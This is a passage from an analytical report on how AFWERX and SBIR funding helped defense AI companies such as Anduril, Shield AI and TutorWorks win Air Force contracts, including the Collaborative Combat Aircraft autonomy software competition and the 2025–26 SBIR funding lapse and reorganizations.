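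The military must approve the security of commercial cloud software before it can run on a classified network, and a small company may have no experience with the process. Accrete first deployed Argus at the Pentagon in 2022, but Accrete (2026) did not announce its deployment on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a Top Secret network, until February 2026. Although Accrete already had a large Pentagon contract, it needed help from Second Front, whose hosting platform, Game Warden, handles much of the security work for other software companies. The gap of more than three years may also have had other causes, including when customers first asked for the product on that network.

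A unit can buy equipment once, but it has to keep paying for AI software's licenses, computing, security updates and retraining. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo* argues that investors look for recurring revenue from production contracts and give less weight to one-time grants.

TutorWorks, which makes an AI language-training game called Mage Duel, shows how uneven that income can be. Players cast spells and complete missions by speaking and writing the language they are learning, while AI characters adjust the difficulty. AFWERX gave the company about $750,000 for the game in 2021 and about $1.5 million more through TACFI in 2024. The National Security Agency funded a Phase III contract worth about $750,000 in 2022. A second Phase III contract, for the Air Force's 517th Training Group, reached about $4 million after the customer added money in 2025. The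 follow-on order in 2026, for licenses and support until September 2027, was worth $121,420.

The order may be smaller because the earlier contract paid for development that is now complete, rather than because the Air Force lost interest. But $121,420 would barely pay for one experienced software engineer, so TutorWorks will need more customers or research money to keep improving the game. It won another Phase I award in June 2026, worth $74,989, to study whether the same design could train people for other Air Force jobs.

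## Autonomy software, programs of record and AFWERX's place in the Pentagon, 2019–2026

Two companies that won early AFWERX funding, Anduril and Shield AI, now compete to supply the software for the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft. Anduril has also turned a small Open award into a program of record. Both companies had other customers and private investors, so AFWERX deserves only part of the credit for their success.

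### Anduril's first awards

Anduril makes surveillance towers, drones and Lattice, software that uses AI to combine data from many sensors and detect people, vehicles and aircraft. *ANDURIL INDUSTRIES INC*, the company's entry in the federal SBIR database, lists three Phase I awards of $50,000 each in 2019 and 2020. Two Phase II awards followed in 2020, one for $701,752 and the other for $12 million. All five came from the Air Force through Open Topics. The Small Business Technology Council counted Anduril among the STRATFI winners, which probably explains why the $12 million award was far larger than a normal Phase II.

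Howell and colleagues described Anduril's 2019 award as its first federal contract, but this is hard to confirm because the database gives only the year. Robertson's *Palmer Luckey’s border surveillance startup is getting $13.5 million* reports that by July 2019 Anduril also had two contracts with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), worth about $5 million in total, and a $13.5 million Marine Corps contract to guard four bases. ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* dates CBP's partnership with Anduril to five test towers in 2019. But Robertson cites a 2018 magazine profile that described a ten-week trial at the border, and the Marines had tested Anduril's drones that year. Federal agencies therefore already knew the company, even if the Air Force signed the first contract.

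### The space surveillance network

The $701,752 award is the one that led to a program of record. The Space Surveillance Network uses more than 200 ground sensors to track satellites and debris. In 2020 it relied on leased point-to-point lines, so one failure could cut off a site. Anduril proposed a mesh network, in which data can take another route when a link fails, and software to set where each sensor looks. The Phase II project was to demonstrate both, using simulated sensors.

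Space Systems Command signed a Phase III contract for the network on July 26, 2021. The contract began at $2.5 million and had grown to $33.6 million by November 2024 as the command added sites, according to HigherGov's *FA882321C0002*. In September 2024 the command signed a second Phase III contract with a ceiling of $99.7 million, and in November Anduril announced that the network had become a five-year program of record. HigherGov's *FA882024DB001* shows that the Space Force had committed roughly $45 million under the second contract by September 2025. In May 2026 the Space Force raised the ceiling to $200 million without committing more money at the time.

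The 2020 Open award, which covered the same network, is a much more likely origin for Anduril's work in space than the 2021 Space Force Pitch Day, where startups competed for Phase II awards. Anduril traces the work to the Pitch Day in its announcement, published by ASDNews. But according to *Space Force Pitch Day Focuses on Pairing Companies with Innovative Technology* (Sodders, 2021), the event took place on August 18 and 19, which was three weeks after Anduril's Phase III contract began. Anduril was also not among the 19 winners listed by SpaceNews.

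The program of record also involves less AI than Anduril's reputation might suggest. The second contract pays the company to install the network at more sites, connect sensors, and operate and monitor the system. The government's description does not mention software that automatically points the sensors, although Anduril says the network will let sensors pass tasks to one another. US Space Command wanted full deployment by the end of 2026. The May 2026 change covers work until September 2027, including upgrades, so it does not show that deployment is late.

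### Thunderdome and the border towers

The Thunderdome contract is closer to autonomy research. In February 2025 AFWERX's contracting office awarded it to Anduril as a Phase III contract, without rival bids, to develop functions for autonomous drones using Lattice and simulation. The contract is worth up to $99 million over five years. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force committed $8.4 million at signing, and the total had reached $42.7 million by November 2025, according to HigherGov's *FA228025D0001*. The contract is for prototypes, and a unit would need another contract to buy a finished product in quantity.

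The same record lists Anduril as a large business, but a company can keep receiving Phase III contracts after it outgrows the small-business limit.

CBP has made the largest purchase of this kind, a Phase III contract for surveillance towers signed in July 2020. HigherGov's *70B02C20D00000019* shows that the contract's ceiling has risen from about $250 million to $2 billion. By July 2026 CBP had committed $877 million. Bloomberg Law's *Anduril’s Border Surveillance Tower Leads R&D Program Contracts* (2026) reports that one order in December 2025, worth at least $367 million, pushed civilian agencies' SBIR and STTR spending commitments about 450 percent above their level a year earlier.

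All of Anduril's listed SBIR awards came from the Air Force. CBP's right to buy the towers without competition therefore probably rests on an Air Force Open award, though the contract record does not identify it. If so, a small Air Force study made it easier for CBP to spend hundreds of millions of dollars with a company it already knew. The purchase was a large commercial success for an SBIR company, but it did not bring AI into the Air Force.

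### Shield AI and Hivemind

Shield AI, founded in 2015, makes Hivemind, software that takes over the job of a pilot or drone operator. It can change an aircraft's route, avoid obstacles and coordinate with other aircraft, and the company designed it to keep working when GPS and radio links fail.

In January 2022 Shield AI announced that it had won the maximum STRATFI award, with Air Force Special Operations Command as its partner (Shield AI, 2022). The announcement gave no dollar figure. *Legal Origins of the Strategic Funding Increase Program* puts the maximum total funding for a STRATFI project, including matching funds, at $60 million.

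Most of the project concerned teams of drones that special operations forces could direct in places where an enemy was jamming signals. Shield AI also agreed to start adapting Hivemind, first in simulation, to ALIA, an electric aircraft from Beta Technologies that was already part of AFWERX's Agility Prime program. Shield AI was already calling Hivemind "combat-proven", and AFWERX was paying to put this existing software on more types of aircraft and to make several aircraft work together.

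### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft contracts

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside the Air Force's crewed fighters. They need two kinds of software. Flight autonomy software handles takeoff, landing and staying on course. Mission autonomy software determines how the aircraft carries out its task, so a fighter pilot only has to give a basic instruction.

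The Air Force ran separate competitions for the aircraft and the mission software. It chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototype aircraft in April 2024. Three months later, officials said five companies were working on mission software but kept their names secret. In February 2026, the Air Force confirmed it was working with Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

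Anduril learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force had not chosen its mission software for the next stage of prototyping, according to Prus in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. The company was already rebuilding the software with its own money. Its engineers had struggled to explain why the software took particular actions in tests and to make it behave in ways that felt natural to military pilots. Anduril hired former fighter pilots, expanded its simulations and built tools for reviewing each flight. The new version first flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft on February 24, 2026.

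On June 17, 2026, the Air Force announced production contracts for both parts of the program. General Atomics will build the FQ-42 and Anduril the FQ-44. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Six companies won places in a six-year pool for mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

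Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options, which fund the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier for the first group of aircraft by summer 2027. That supplier will still face competition, because the Air Force can license software from any company in the pool during the six years.

The Air Force can switch suppliers this way because it owns the technical standard that connects the software to the aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every supplier has to follow it, so that any company's software can run on any compliant aircraft. Shield AI (2026) reported that Hivemind was flying on Anduril's YFQ-44A by June 2026, although Anduril sells a rival product. Without such a standard, a software company would probably need to build its own aircraft or persuade a competitor to share one.

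### Who tests the software

The companies do much of the flight testing themselves. In February 2026 Collins's software, Sidekick, controlled a General Atomics YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent commands. Anduril plans flights in which military operators directly oversee its software.

The Air Force will assess the three companies' progress after the first six months and pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs. In September 2026 it was preparing to test the aircraft and their software in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

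The June announcement does not name the official who must approve the software before a unit can use it in combat, or say whether an independent test office will examine it first. The Air Force chose the three companies partly for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". Given this emphasis on speed, it would be useful to know who could delay software that arrived on time but performed unsafely.

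### How much credit AFWERX deserves

Shield AI's STRATFI award is the best evidence for AFWERX's influence on the CCA software. The award paid for work on getting several uncrewed aircraft to cooperate, which is also the focus of Shield AI's CCA contract. The earlier work probably helped, but it was for special operations drones, and the company has not said how much of it went into the CCA version.

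The case for Anduril is weaker, since the company says it paid for its CCA mission software itself. Thunderdome funded other work on autonomous aircraft with Lattice over the same period, so some of the results may have carried over to the CCA software. The other four companies in the pool are established contractors that did not need AFWERX to introduce them to the Air Force.

Private capital mattered more, at least for Anduril. After losing in 2025, the company could afford to keep rebuilding a product that had no CCA contract. An SBIR award can help a startup raise money, as Howell and colleagues found, but Anduril had the investor Peter Thiel's backing when it began in 2017, two years before its first Air Force award. By March 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

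Other military buyers helped Anduril grow. DIU signed a contract that let the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines buy its counter-drone systems as a service, according to C4ISRNET's *DIU awards Anduril Industries contract for counter-drone AI technology*. In 2025 the Marine Corps gave Anduril a ten-year, $642 million program of record to protect bases from small drones, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Awarded 10-Year $642M Program of Record* (2025). That is more than three times the ceiling of Anduril's current contract for the space surveillance network.

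The CCA program's rules shaped the result most. The common standard let a software company compete without an aircraft, and repeated rounds let Anduril compete again after losing. AFWERX had helped two of the competitors earlier, but both would probably have entered without it.

AFWERX may have mattered more to smaller autonomy companies. Darkhive, a drone company in San Antonio, received a $5 million Phase III contract from AFWERX in 2023 to test autonomy software on several types of drone. In 2026 it won $49.7 million from APFIT, the Pentagon program for early production that also funded Ditto. It was APFIT's largest award so far. Firestorm Labs began with a Phase I study in May 2023, and by April 2026 its Tempest drone was flying with a Marine unit at an exercise in the Philippines. APFIT awarded the company up to $30 million the next month. Neither company has announced a program of record,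 so each will need a buyer when the APFIT money runs out.

### The lapse in funding authority

AFWERX's ability to find the next such company depends on Congress. The law authorizing SBIR and STTR expired on September 30, 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards. The Senate passed a renewal on March 3, 2026, the House followed on March 17, and President Trump signed it on April 13, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The programs are now authorized through September 30, 2031.

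The lapse was hardest on companies that had not yet won an award. CBP was able to place its $367 million order with Anduril during the lapse because the order used an existing Phase III contract and CBP's own budget. A startup waiting for its first $50,000 or $300,000 had no existing contract to use. Clouse reported that AFWERX and SpaceWERX opened new competitions after the renewal. SpaceWERX announced a new group of STRATFI winners in August 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *SpaceWERX Announces 2026.1 STRATFI Initiative Awardees*).

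The new law also requires agencies to limit how many proposals a company can submit, starting in fiscal 2027. Agencies must check applicants' funding and affiliations for foreign security risks, which could slow down AI startups with investors abroad.

The Strategic Breakthrough awards created by the law, worth up to $30 million each, may be rare. An agency can spend no more than 0.5 percent of its SBIR money on them, according to the Congressional Research Service. All federal agencies together made $4.4 billion in SBIR awards in fiscal 2022, and 0.5 percent of that is $22 million, less than one award of the maximum size. The Pentagon could make smaller awards or spread the payments over several years, but the program is unlikely to get many AI companies into the defense budget.

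### The 2026 reorganizations

While AFWERX waited for Congress, the Pentagon was reorganizing the offices around it. In the Department of War's January 9 memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that companies faced "a maze of competing front doors". The memo put six organizations, including DIU and CDAO, under a single chief technology officer. The department's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* identifies that officer as Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

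AFWERX belongs to the Air Force, so it was not one of the six. But Hegseth gave each service 90 days to present a plan for its own innovation offices, including how it would reduce duplication. He also made DIU the Pentagon's "primary interface" with commercial companies for adopting products quickly, which was much the same job AFWERX had been doing for the Air Force since 2017.

AFRL announced its own reorganization on April 24, combining 11 organizations into seven. AFWERX and SpaceWERX joined a new Technology Transition Office along with parts of three other directorates. The two kept their names and structure, and the laboratory cut no staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort*. AFRL said it would measure success mainly by how quickly it matures technology and delivers it to program offices. Neither measure would show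 whether a unit kept using a product after delivery.

The January memo also requires the senior officials who manage groups of military programs to set aside money for adding new technology quickly, starting with the fiscal 2028 budget. This may matter more to AFWERX's companies, because the reserve could fund some SBIR prototypes through the "valley of death" if it is large enough and officials do not spend it on upgrades from their existing contractors.

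### What AFWERX, DIU and CDAO buy

AFWERX mainly funds studies and prototypes. DIU's work is closer to purchasing, because it looks for commercial products that any part of the Pentagon could adopt. CDAO is responsible for AI and data infrastructure that many organizations can share. A startup with an unproven use for its software would usually fit AFWERX best, while one with a finished product that several military services want has more reason to approach DIU.

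The largest AI developers, such as Google and OpenAI, cannot receive AFWERX's main funding, SBIR awards, because they have far more than the 500 employees the program allows. AFWERX can pay a small company to build an Air Force product on one of their models, but to have the developer adapt the model itself, the Air Force has to use DIU, CDAO or its own ordinary contracts.
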